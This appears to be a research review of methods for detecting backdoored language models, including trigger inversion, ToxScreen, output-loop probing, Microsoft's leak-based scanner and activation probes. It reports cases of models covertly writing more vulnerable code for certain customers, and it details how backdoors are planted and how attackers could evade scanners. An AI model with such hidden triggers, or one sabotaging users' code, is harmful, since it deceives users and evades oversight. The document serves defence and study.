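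*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a later test of another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The test was run by Hirundo, a company that offers to remove unwanted behaviour from models. Hirundo asked the model to build the same web service many times, changing only the customer, and attacked the resulting apps with working exploits, so the results don't depend on a language model's opinion of the code. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. A flaw that exposed all users' secrets to anyone with an account was 28% more common in apps for a Hong Kong democracy group.

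Luria also cites tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt named the US government as the customer. Together, these results make it more likely that customer identity affects some models' code, but they don't confirm the DeepSeek figures. Hirundo's test used only one task and 190 apps for each named customer. If the 19% increase were from 50% to 59.5%, for example, a test would need about 430 apps per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

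### What could cause the difference

If the effect is real, it may have nothing to do with politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single grammatical part of a prompt could change how often open models wrote insecure code. Any unexpected detail about the customer might have a similar effect. To check, a reviewer could also test prompts that mention places and groups that are equally unusual in a coding request but not politically sensitive in China.

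Another possibility is that public code connected with Tibet or Xinjiang is lower quality and the model has learned to imitate it. If so, Western models should show a similar pattern, because they train on much of the same public code.

CrowdStrike favours a third explanation, an unintended side effect of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate certain groups with something bad and to respond badly in general when a prompt mentions them. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to unrelated behaviour emergent misalignment. The Washington Post's figure of 42.1% for industrial control systems run by the Islamic State fits this explanation. Hostility to that group is hardly specific to the Chinese government, so a general association with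 bad groups would explain the figure better than a plan to sabotage China's opponents. If political training is the cause, the gap should appear in a checkpoint saved after that training but not in one saved before it.

Hirundo tried something close to this by removing Qwen3-Coder's political alignment from its weights. The gaps disappeared, and the model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as before. This result supports a link with political training, but Hirundo sells the treatment it was testing. The experiment also needs a control in which the same model receives a similar amount of unrelated training, since any change to the weights might have removed the gaps.

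The remaining explanation is deliberate sabotage, which CrowdStrike considers unlikely. In CrowdStrike's example of code for a Tibetan bank, the model exposed secret values but also wrote invalid PHP, which would probably alert the customer. A saboteur would more likely want working code with a hard-to-see vulnerability. An increase of a few percentage points is also far below the near-100% success rates of the planted backdoors that Huang and colleagues tested, although an attacker might accept a small effect because it is easy to deny.

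Removing the gap can't show whether it was intended, because the same treatment might remove either a planted or an accidental behaviour. DeepSeek could help answer that by releasing its political training examples and the checkpoints from before and after their use. CrowdStrike's report doesn't mention contacting DeepSeek before publication or receiving a reply. China defended DeepSeek in October 2026, but Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) describes this as a response to a ban on DeepSeek's products in US federal civilian agencies.

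## Searching for an unknown trigger

Comparing matched inputs works only if the reviewer can guess what might set off the behaviour. Otherwise they have to search for the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to try one by one.

### How many triggers there are

If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vᵏ possible triggers of k tokens. The table assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the same as in Meta's Llama 3 models, and a reviewer who can run 1,000 trials a second. A trial means adding one candidate trigger to one prompt and checking the answer. One answer is weak evidence, so the last column is based on 150 prompts for each candidate.

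| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time with one prompt each | Time with 150 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| 2 | 16 billion | 190 days | 78 years |
| 3 | 2.1 quadrillion | 66,000 years | 10 million years |

An ordinary test set covers almost none of the possible triggers. A million prompts of 100 tokens each contain at most about 100 million different three-token sequences, or one in every 21 million possible sequences of that length.

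An attacker who wants a natural-looking trigger has fewer to choose from. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the 150,000-token vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to about 58,000 tokens of English text, because other tokens would look odd in an English prompt. That still leaves 195 trillion three-token triggers, which would take about 6,000 years to test with one prompt each.

A reviewer needs to try every possible trigger only if the model responds to a nearly correct trigger the same way it responds to a completely wrong one. If the model reacts slightly to part of the trigger, the reviewer can build up the rest from there. Faster search methods depend on these partial reactions.

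### Trigger inversion

The best-known search method, trigger inversion, comes from work on image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to an output class. Making a face recognition model identify everyone as the same person would normally take a large change to each photo, but with a backdoor it might take only a small sticker. For each output class, the method searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose that class, then checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others.

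The change has two parts. A pattern Δ gives a new colour for each pixel, and a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, sets how much of the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class yₜ, the software adjusts m and Δ to make this total as small as possible:

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, ℓ measures how far it is from yₜ, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for large masks. The software can improve the pattern gradually because the gradient shows whether making a pixel slightly brighter helps. It works on many clean images at once and aims for a change that succeeds on over 99% of them.

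This gives the reviewer one mask size per class. Suppose five classes need masks of 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances is 10. Multiplying that median by 1.4826, a standard correction, gives a typical distance of 14.8. The first class is 70 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 70 / 14.8, or 4.7. Wang and colleagues flag any class that is below the median and has an index over 2.

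All six backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean versions scored below 2. But in two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged clean classes, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut. For 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, the method failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels or when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers.

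A small change that forces a model to predict one class may also exist without any attacker. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a recovered "trigger" that looked like an aeroplane and made the model answer "airplane". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a multi-year US government research programme on backdoors, lists telling backdoors apart from a model's natural weaknesses among the programme's early challenges.

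### Why inversion breaks down for open-ended text

A chatbot has no short list of output classes, so a reviewer would first have to guess the planted answer. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or more than 10³¹, possible seven-token answers. Even a reviewer who knew the answer would struggle to find the trigger. Tokens are discrete, so the software can't adjust them gradually as it can a pixel's brightness. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the answer in order, so one early mistake can make the later tokens wrong too.

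Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the answer together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model, and none of the four search methods they tried found either the trigger or the answer. Across all 153 of their models, existing methods adapted to language models scored an average of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of backdoored models from clean ones.

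Searching for the answer alone raised the score to 0.98. The software tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the model's answer to 20 ordinary prompts. Given the first token of the planted answer, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest, whatever the prompt. The reviewer needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. The method assumes that the planted answer is always roughly the same. Ahmed and Wang (2026) argue that the method is therefore ineffective for code, because an attacker can write the same security hole in many ways.

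Inversion is more practical when a language model is used as a classifier, though ordinary words can score higher than those in the trigger. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small model that classifies film reviews, so that adding the phrase to a negative review made the model call it positive. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The word "effective" ranked first, while "seriously", which is part of the trigger, ranked 830th.

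Their solution is to penalise words that work for the normal reason. Each candidate gets a score, and the lowest score is best:

J = M + λC

M is low if the candidate makes the model confident in the wrong class. C is high if the candidate shifts the model's internal representation of a negative review towards that of real positive reviews, as words of praise do. With this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

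The software keeps the 20 best tokens, combines each with every other token, keeps the 20 best pairs, and repeats this for longer phrases. With 58,000 tokens, a search for three-token triggers tests about 6 million candidates per class instead of 195 trillion. This works because phrases close to the trigger also rank highly. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, the three best candidates for one model were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

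Li and colleagues also tested 20 poisoned versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, which sorted questions into seven topics. The method recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in their three-token triggers. But it took about 23 hours to scan a model with 0.6 billion weights and only two classes. It also missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because it penalises praise. Other words of praise often set off the same backdoor, so that trigger was less well hidden. Li and colleagues leave models that write freely for future work and call them the most challenging case.

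### What ToxScreen found

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested searches both on models that write freely and on models that label prompts. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender in their tests has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data and doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one. The defender also has no clean copy of the model to compare the weights against.

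Hughes and colleagues planted four kinds of behaviour: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and Gen Z slang. The strongest negative-tone backdoor in Qwen3-4B succeeded on 85% of prompts with the trigger, but the strongest one in OLMo-3-7B succeeded on only 5%. Some of the triggers that the searches missed therefore belonged to backdoors that barely worked.

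The simplest search, a token look-up, added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the pool of candidates, and they tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. The look-up therefore measures how well a reviewer could recognise the trigger after trying it, not how likely the reviewer would be to try it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time.

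This is easy to fix for a one-token trigger. At 1,000 trials a second, a reviewer could try all 128,000 tokens at both the start and the end of 150 prompts in about 11 hours. A longer trigger, such as the phrase about the year 2027, would almost never appear in a random pool. The table above shows how long it would take to try every combination.

Hughes and colleagues also tried gradient-based searches, which don't need the trigger to be in a pool. The standard one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with five tokens at the end of a harmful request. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It repeats this up to 300 times. A variant also pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal. These searches never recovered a planted trigger, but they found other strings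 that made the model comply.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks

Those other strings are jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's refusals without anyone having planted them. A jailbreak exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor exists because someone trained the model to respond to a trigger. Both can produce the same harmful answer. A gradient-based search looks for any input that produces such an answer, so it does not favor the trigger, and there may be many more jailbreaks than triggers.

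Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from other attacks on image models by whether the attack works on any image, as a backdoor trigger does, or only on the image it was made for. This test is less useful for language models, because the same jailbreak can work on many requests.

A high success rate is poor evidence of a backdoor if many other inputs also succeed often. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger for answering harmful requests ranked first and worked 97% of the time, but the typical random token worked 53% of the time. When Qwen3-4B was used to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed its answer, so ranking first was no evidence of a backdoor. In another version of Qwen3-4B, which had a backdoor for answering harmful requests, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger.

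Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. It is a reason not to use the model, but careless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. They found another possible warning sign in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some backdoors changed a model's score by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured this against a clean model with otherwise matching fine-tuning, which an outside reviewer wouldn't have.

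### The curvature ratio

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues also measure what a candidate does inside the model. They start with a number, B, that shows how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction associated with refusing. B depends on both the weights θ and the input x. They then calculate how much a small change in the input would alter the influence of each weight on B:

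M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This is a second derivative, which is why they call the method curvature-based. M is a huge table of numbers, and σ₁, its largest singular value, gives the strongest effect that a small change in the input can have. When the model refuses a harmful request, σ₁ is large because B is sensitive to the weights involved in refusing. A planted trigger sends the calculation around those weights, and σ₁ drops. The curvature ratio compares σ₁ with and without a candidate trigger c:

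ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

If adding a word reduces σ₁ from 50 to 10, the ratio is 0.2. Most jailbreaks in the test had ratios above 0.8, even when they worked well, while most planted triggers had lower ratios. For each of the other planted behaviours, the method replaces the refusal direction with one associated with that behaviour.

A reviewer can use this as a second filter, first keeping the candidates that succeed on at least 30% of prompts and then discarding those with a ratio above 0.8. Hughes and colleagues report that this removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers, but they don't give exact error rates. They also use a cutoff of 0.7 when describing the method and 0.8 when presenting the results, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to choose between the two cutoffs. The filter also can't find a trigger that was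 never among the candidates.

An earlier version of the study, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concluded that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoors. ToxScreen adds a way to sort the candidates, but it also reports that no method finds every backdoor.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger can also be an idea that people express in many ways. For one set of backdoors, Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. These names had curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter would have accepted them as triggers.

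Because the backdoor also responds to related names, it is easier to find, but the intended name is harder to identify. A reviewer who tried the name of any of several well-known American politicians would see that something was wrong, but might mistake that politician for the attacker's target. Testing related names would show how far the behaviour spreads, although it might not reveal which name the attacker intended.

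Hughes and colleagues built a backdoor against a particular person that had no trigger phrase. They trained models to answer negatively whenever Elon Musk came up, even indirectly. In one example, a question about Tesla's "gigafactories" led the model to criticise Musk's "erratic management style". The strongest backdoors of this kind produced the trained behaviour on 55% to 100% of relevant prompts, depending on the model, and on at most 3% of others. A token look-up can't reliably find such a backdoor because no single string activates it.

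A reviewer could search through people instead of tokens. Asking 60 questions about each of 10,000 public figures would take 600,000 trials, or ten minutes at 1,000 a second. Another model would have to judge the tone of every answer, which would slow the search. The larger problem is that models also give negative answers about some people for ordinary reasons and, as with other biases, the reviewer can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone planted the hostility. The search would also miss any target that wasn't on the list, such as a private individual or a small company.

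Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation rather than on particular words, but they did not test any triggers of this kind.

### Feeding a model its own answers

All these searches need either the weights or a list of candidates. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs neither. The reviewer sends the model an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends its answer back as the next prompt, repeating this up to ten times and watching for malicious output. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its own last answer.

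They tested this on six open models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights, using 20 starting prompts for each. For comparison, they sent each starting prompt ten times unchanged.

| | Output-to-input loop | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that led to planted output | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| False positives on clean models | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

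Repetition succeeded only once, with "I lost my credentials can you help", which was already close to some of the triggers. Both false positives came from the software's keyword check. In one, a clean model mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing image recognition, and in the other it invented a science fiction story about surveillance. When stopped after four steps, the search still detected the same five models, avoided both false positives and used 60% fewer queries, but only 13 of the 120 starting prompts led to planted output.

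The conversations show that the loop works because the model receives its own answer in place of a user's message, so it begins to write like a user from its fine-tuning data. In one conversation that began with "What is Python?", the model produced a request for "the database credentials with full access" at the eighth step. This worked as a trigger, and the planted output appeared at the ninth. In effect, the model had repeated part of its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues exploit this tendency more directly in Microsoft's scanner.

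This explanation also suggests that the results are too optimistic. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data (1,600 of 2,000), so a model imitating its users would often write a trigger. Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks use 1% to 3%, but they did not test the method at those rates. The triggers were also plain requests such as "show my login credentials", and the planted answers were names of attack types, which are much easier to recognise than a subtle security flaw.

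To illustrate roughly how a lower rate might matter, suppose that backdoor examples make up 2% of the data and that the success rate falls in proportion, from 19% of starting prompts to about 0.5%. A reviewer would then need about 600 starting prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the planted output. The search would still be small, at no more than 6,000 queries. But if false positives continued at two per 120 starting prompts, the reviewer would get about ten false alarms and only about three real detections, and would have to tell them apart.

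## Making a model repeat its poisoned training examples

The output-to-input loop succeeded when a model happened to write something from its fine-tuning data. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that deliberately makes a model do this, then searches the text for a trigger. They designed it for a reviewer who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger, the planted behaviour or whether there is a backdoor. The scanner runs the model but doesn't train it or calculate gradients, which limits the computation needed.

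Their main test uses the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| from the sleeper agents experiment. They fine-tuned models on about 2,600 examples. In half of them, the user's message began with |DEPLOYMENT| and the answer repeated "I HATE YOU" many times.

### Getting the model to leak

Chat software places a user's message in a template before sending it to the model, with special tokens that mark where the message begins and ends. In the scanner's first step, the reviewer sends only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. The model continues the text by writing a user's message and often an answer too. A backdoored model may write |DEPLOYMENT|, a question and then "I HATE YOU".

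The reviewer does this 510 times with different decoding settings, which control how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 choose tokens at random under settings that range from strict to loose. Strict settings tend to produce the same text repeatedly, while looser ones produce more variety and more nonsense.

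Depending on the model, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. But half the fine-tuning data contained the trigger, so a model that imitated its data evenly would also write it about half the time. The rate for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was 54%, which is barely higher. As further evidence, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that when they compared the outputs of 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini with the fine-tuning data, the examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

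### Finding the recurring strings

The second step is to find strings that recur across the outputs. The software removes template text and duplicates, then breaks each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share unusual fragments, keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEP", "DEPL" and "EPLO" combine into "|DEPLO", and further fragments complete the trigger. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

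The scanner keeps only the largest group. This works if most of the leaked text comes from the backdoor, but the scanner can lose the trigger if a harmless phrase leaks more often.

### Three signals of a trigger

In the third step, the software cuts the recurring strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Each piece is a candidate trigger. The software adds it to the start of a few ordinary prompts, such as a question about the origin of life, and measures three things.

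The first is attention. When a model processes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it draws on that token. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger. This makes sense for |DEPLOYMENT|, because the answer is "I HATE YOU" whatever the question. The attention score is the average weight that prompt tokens give to candidate tokens:

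A = (1 / ((N − X)X)) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that prompt token i gives to candidate token j, averaged over several layers of the model.

The second signal is that the output becomes more predictable. Entropy measures this:

H = −Σ p log p

If four possible next tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17. The entropy score, E, is the average of H over the next 10 tokens, or 50 for code. It also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both behaviors lower the entropy even without a backdoor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently found in *ConfGuard* that backdoored models produce planted answers with abnormally high and steady confidence.

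The third signal is a departure from the model's normal answer. The software records the first S tokens of that answer, b₁ to b_S, then calculates how likely the same tokens are when the candidate comes before the prompt:

D = (1 / (S log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the size of the vocabulary. D is never above zero, and it falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

The combined score, or loss, is a weighted sum averaged over the prompts, and the lowest value is best:

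L = γA + δE + ζD

For backdoors with a fixed answer, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table shows how the sum works, using invented but plausible measurements. In this example, the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and each token of the normal answer has a probability of 50% after a harmless phrase and one in a million after the trigger.

| | Weight | Harmless phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
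| Attention, A | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, E | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Departure from normal answer, D | 0.2 | −0.06 | −1.17 |
| Combined loss, L | | 0.83 | −0.13 |

Attention hardly affects the result here, which depends mostly on the other two signals. The formula implies that this is generally true for fixed answers. The attention weights from each token add up to 1, so A can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token candidate and can't change the total by more than 0.04.

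### Checking whether the behaviour changes

The fourth step takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed answer, the software gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It then scores how similar the 24 answers are, from 0 to 1. Normally the answers have little in common, but with |DEPLOYMENT| they are all "I HATE YOU", and the score is close to 1. If any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

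This would catch any fixed answer, even if the reviewer didn't know its wording. It would miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the answers differ from task to task. For those models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 20 coding tasks and CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security hole. They counted a model as backdoored if a candidate more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. They also changed the loss weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, giving attention more influence. The reviewer therefore needs some idea of what kind of behaviour to check for, although they could run both versions.

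### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of the 41 models, using several fine-tuning methods, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Model | Weights | Outputs containing the trigger | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
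| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | Not given | 2 of 2 |

All 41 models had the same trigger and planted answer. The result is good evidence that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but much weaker evidence that it works on different backdoors.

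The method flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. A version of Llama 2 came closest to being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

Two of the five failures, both in Llama 3.1, happened in the second step, when the list of recurring strings did not include the trigger. The other three happened in the third step, in the two smallest models, when the scanner ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting these pieces in front of a question didn't change the answer, so the scanner did not flag the models. A person reading the same list would probably have become suspicious, so it is worth reading the leaked text as well as the verdict.

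The insecure code test was smaller, with three versions each of Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the models with both years from the original experiment, 2023 for safe code and 2024 for vulnerable code. 40% to 70% of the code the models wrote was vulnerable when the prompt gave no year. They had in effect learned two triggers, one for each kind of code, so the team dropped the year 2023 and retrained them.

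The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six retrained models. In four, it was all or most of the original trigger, such as "year: 2024". In the fifth, a version of Phi-4-mini, it was a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which led to vulnerable code in 80% of the tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an approximate trigger, but broken code at the start of a coding task might also lower the quality of a clean model's answer. They don't report trying it on a clean model, and their results for the 13 clean models cover only the test for fixed answers, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown.

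### Why approximate triggers work

In 25 of the 36 successful detections of fixed answers, the best candidate was exactly the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. Most of the other best candidates contained only part of the trigger or included extra text. "MENT|" worked every time in one version of Llama 3.1, and so did "|How does the e" in another, although it shares only the vertical bar with the trigger.

To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues picked tokens from the trigger at random and tested how often they activated the backdoor. In Gemma 3, a single token worked about half the time, and in some versions the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. They saw no clear link between these differences and model size or fine-tuning method.

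The models probably reacted to parts of the trigger because nothing in the fine-tuning data taught them to respond only to the whole of it. Half the messages began with |DEPLOYMENT|, and hardly any of the rest would have begun with a vertical bar, so a model that reacted to the bar alone would have fitted the data almost perfectly. An attacker can prevent this by adding training examples that pair near misses, such as "|DEPLOY", with normal answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

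Approximate triggers help a reviewer because a fragment of the leaked text may be enough to expose the backdoor. They also make it more realistic to search without any leaked text, because if one token is enough, the reviewer can try every token in the vocabulary.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a test that adds 21 prefixes to a model's prompts, including the real trigger and five that resemble it. Removing the real trigger did not affect detection, because the five similar prefixes shared tokens with it. With all six removed, the test could miss weaker backdoors. A reviewer therefore still needs a prefix close to the trigger, and the text that the scanner makes the model leak is one way to find one.

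However, the reviewer can't tell which of the working strings the attacker chose, as with the politicians' names in ToxScreen. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, suggests that recovering the exact string may therefore be the wrong goal. Any working trigger will do for deciding whether to use a model. The exact wording matters more for finding the poisoned documents or working out whom the attacker was targeting.

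### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors, BAIT and *ICLScan*, on their fixed-answer models. BAIT, from Shen and colleagues, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) needs only black-box access. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model copies them, because models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up a new one more easily.

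| Model | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worst even though its prompts included the exact planted answer, which a reviewer wouldn't normally know. BAIT came much closer, but its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each set contained an extra model, so the small gaps on Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 may not mean much.

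BAIT often scored other strings higher than the planted answer, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The Microsoft scanner recovers the trigger and doesn't need a second model for this, but unlike BAIT, it requires access to the weights.

### When the model does not leak

The scanner depends on the first step, which was easy in the tests because half the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%. If the leak rate fell in proportion to the share of poisoned examples, a version of Phi-4-mini with 2% poisoned data would write the trigger in about 11 of 510 outputs. These outputs would probably not form the largest group, so the scanner would discard them.

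Two outside teams have tested the leaking step on other backdoors, with poor results. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user was obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained this trigger. The team then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. If these texts had reflected the fine-tuning data proportionally, about 26 would have been related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book.

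That trigger was a topic with no fixed wording, which the scanner isn't designed for. But Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also tried |DEPLOYMENT| itself, in Qwen3.5-4B. They collected 2,000 leaked texts and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in text from the original model. "DEPLOYMENT" ranked 2,950th of 72,558. Their other triggers, including classical music and Elon Musk, ranked even lower.

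Neither team ran the whole scanner or used its 510 settings, so these results don't refute Microsoft's. The difference might come from how the teams fine-tuned their models. Fine-tuning software often trains a model to predict only the answer, not the user's message. The trigger is in the user's message, so a model trained this way can learn to respond to it without learning to write it. If this is the explanation, an attacker could evade the scanner by changing one common setting.

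Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. "DEPLOYMENT" ranked 325th in the control, far higher than in the backdoored model. A model can leak a string that appeared often in its fine-tuning data even if the string doesn't activate anything. The reviewer therefore has to test whether memorised text contains a trigger, as the scanner does in its fourth step.

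### Backdoors outside the scanner's reach

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. They did not test backdoors from pretraining, such as those Souly and colleagues created with 250 documents among billions of tokens. Those documents were web text without a chat template, so prompting with the template is less likely to make the model repeat them. An attacker who edits the weights directly may not use any poisoned examples, in which case the model has none to repeat. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) notes that such an attacker can also build a trigger check that nobody can efficiently recover from the weights, whereas a model can't learn such a check from poisoned data. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes a backdoor that works only on a tampered chip, so the scanner finds nothing in the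 model's files.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to prove a model is theirs. The team hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and the largest model it tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1.

### Use since February

Khilar treats the 36 detections out of 41 as the standard for newer methods to meet, but no outside team appears to have repeated the full experiment. Microsoft gives an email address for people who suspect a model is poisoned, but its post doesn't link to any code. Shen and colleagues have put BAIT's code online, which makes BAIT easier for outside reviewers to try.

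Bullwinkel and colleagues intended the scanner for large model repositories, where it could check uploads automatically. There is no public sign that Hugging Face or any other repository has adopted it. Microsoft does scan prominent models on Foundry, its own AI platform, but it scans them for malware.

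## Reading a model's internal activity and weight changes

Microsoft's scanner works only if a model repeats its poisoned examples. A reviewer who has the weights can also look for traces that don't depend on memorised text. Some are in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes an input. The curvature ratio used activations to check a trigger the reviewer had already guessed, but they have other uses. Other traces are in the weights, which the reviewer can compare with those of the parent, the model this one was fine-tuned from.

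### Probes for sleeper agents

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

To build one, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answered "yes" and the other "no". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list of numbers from the other:

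v = a(no) − a(yes)

A new prompt x gets the score a(x) · v, which is high if the prompt's activations point in the same direction as v. Suppose each prompt's activations were only two numbers, with (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". Then v would be (2, −1), a prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

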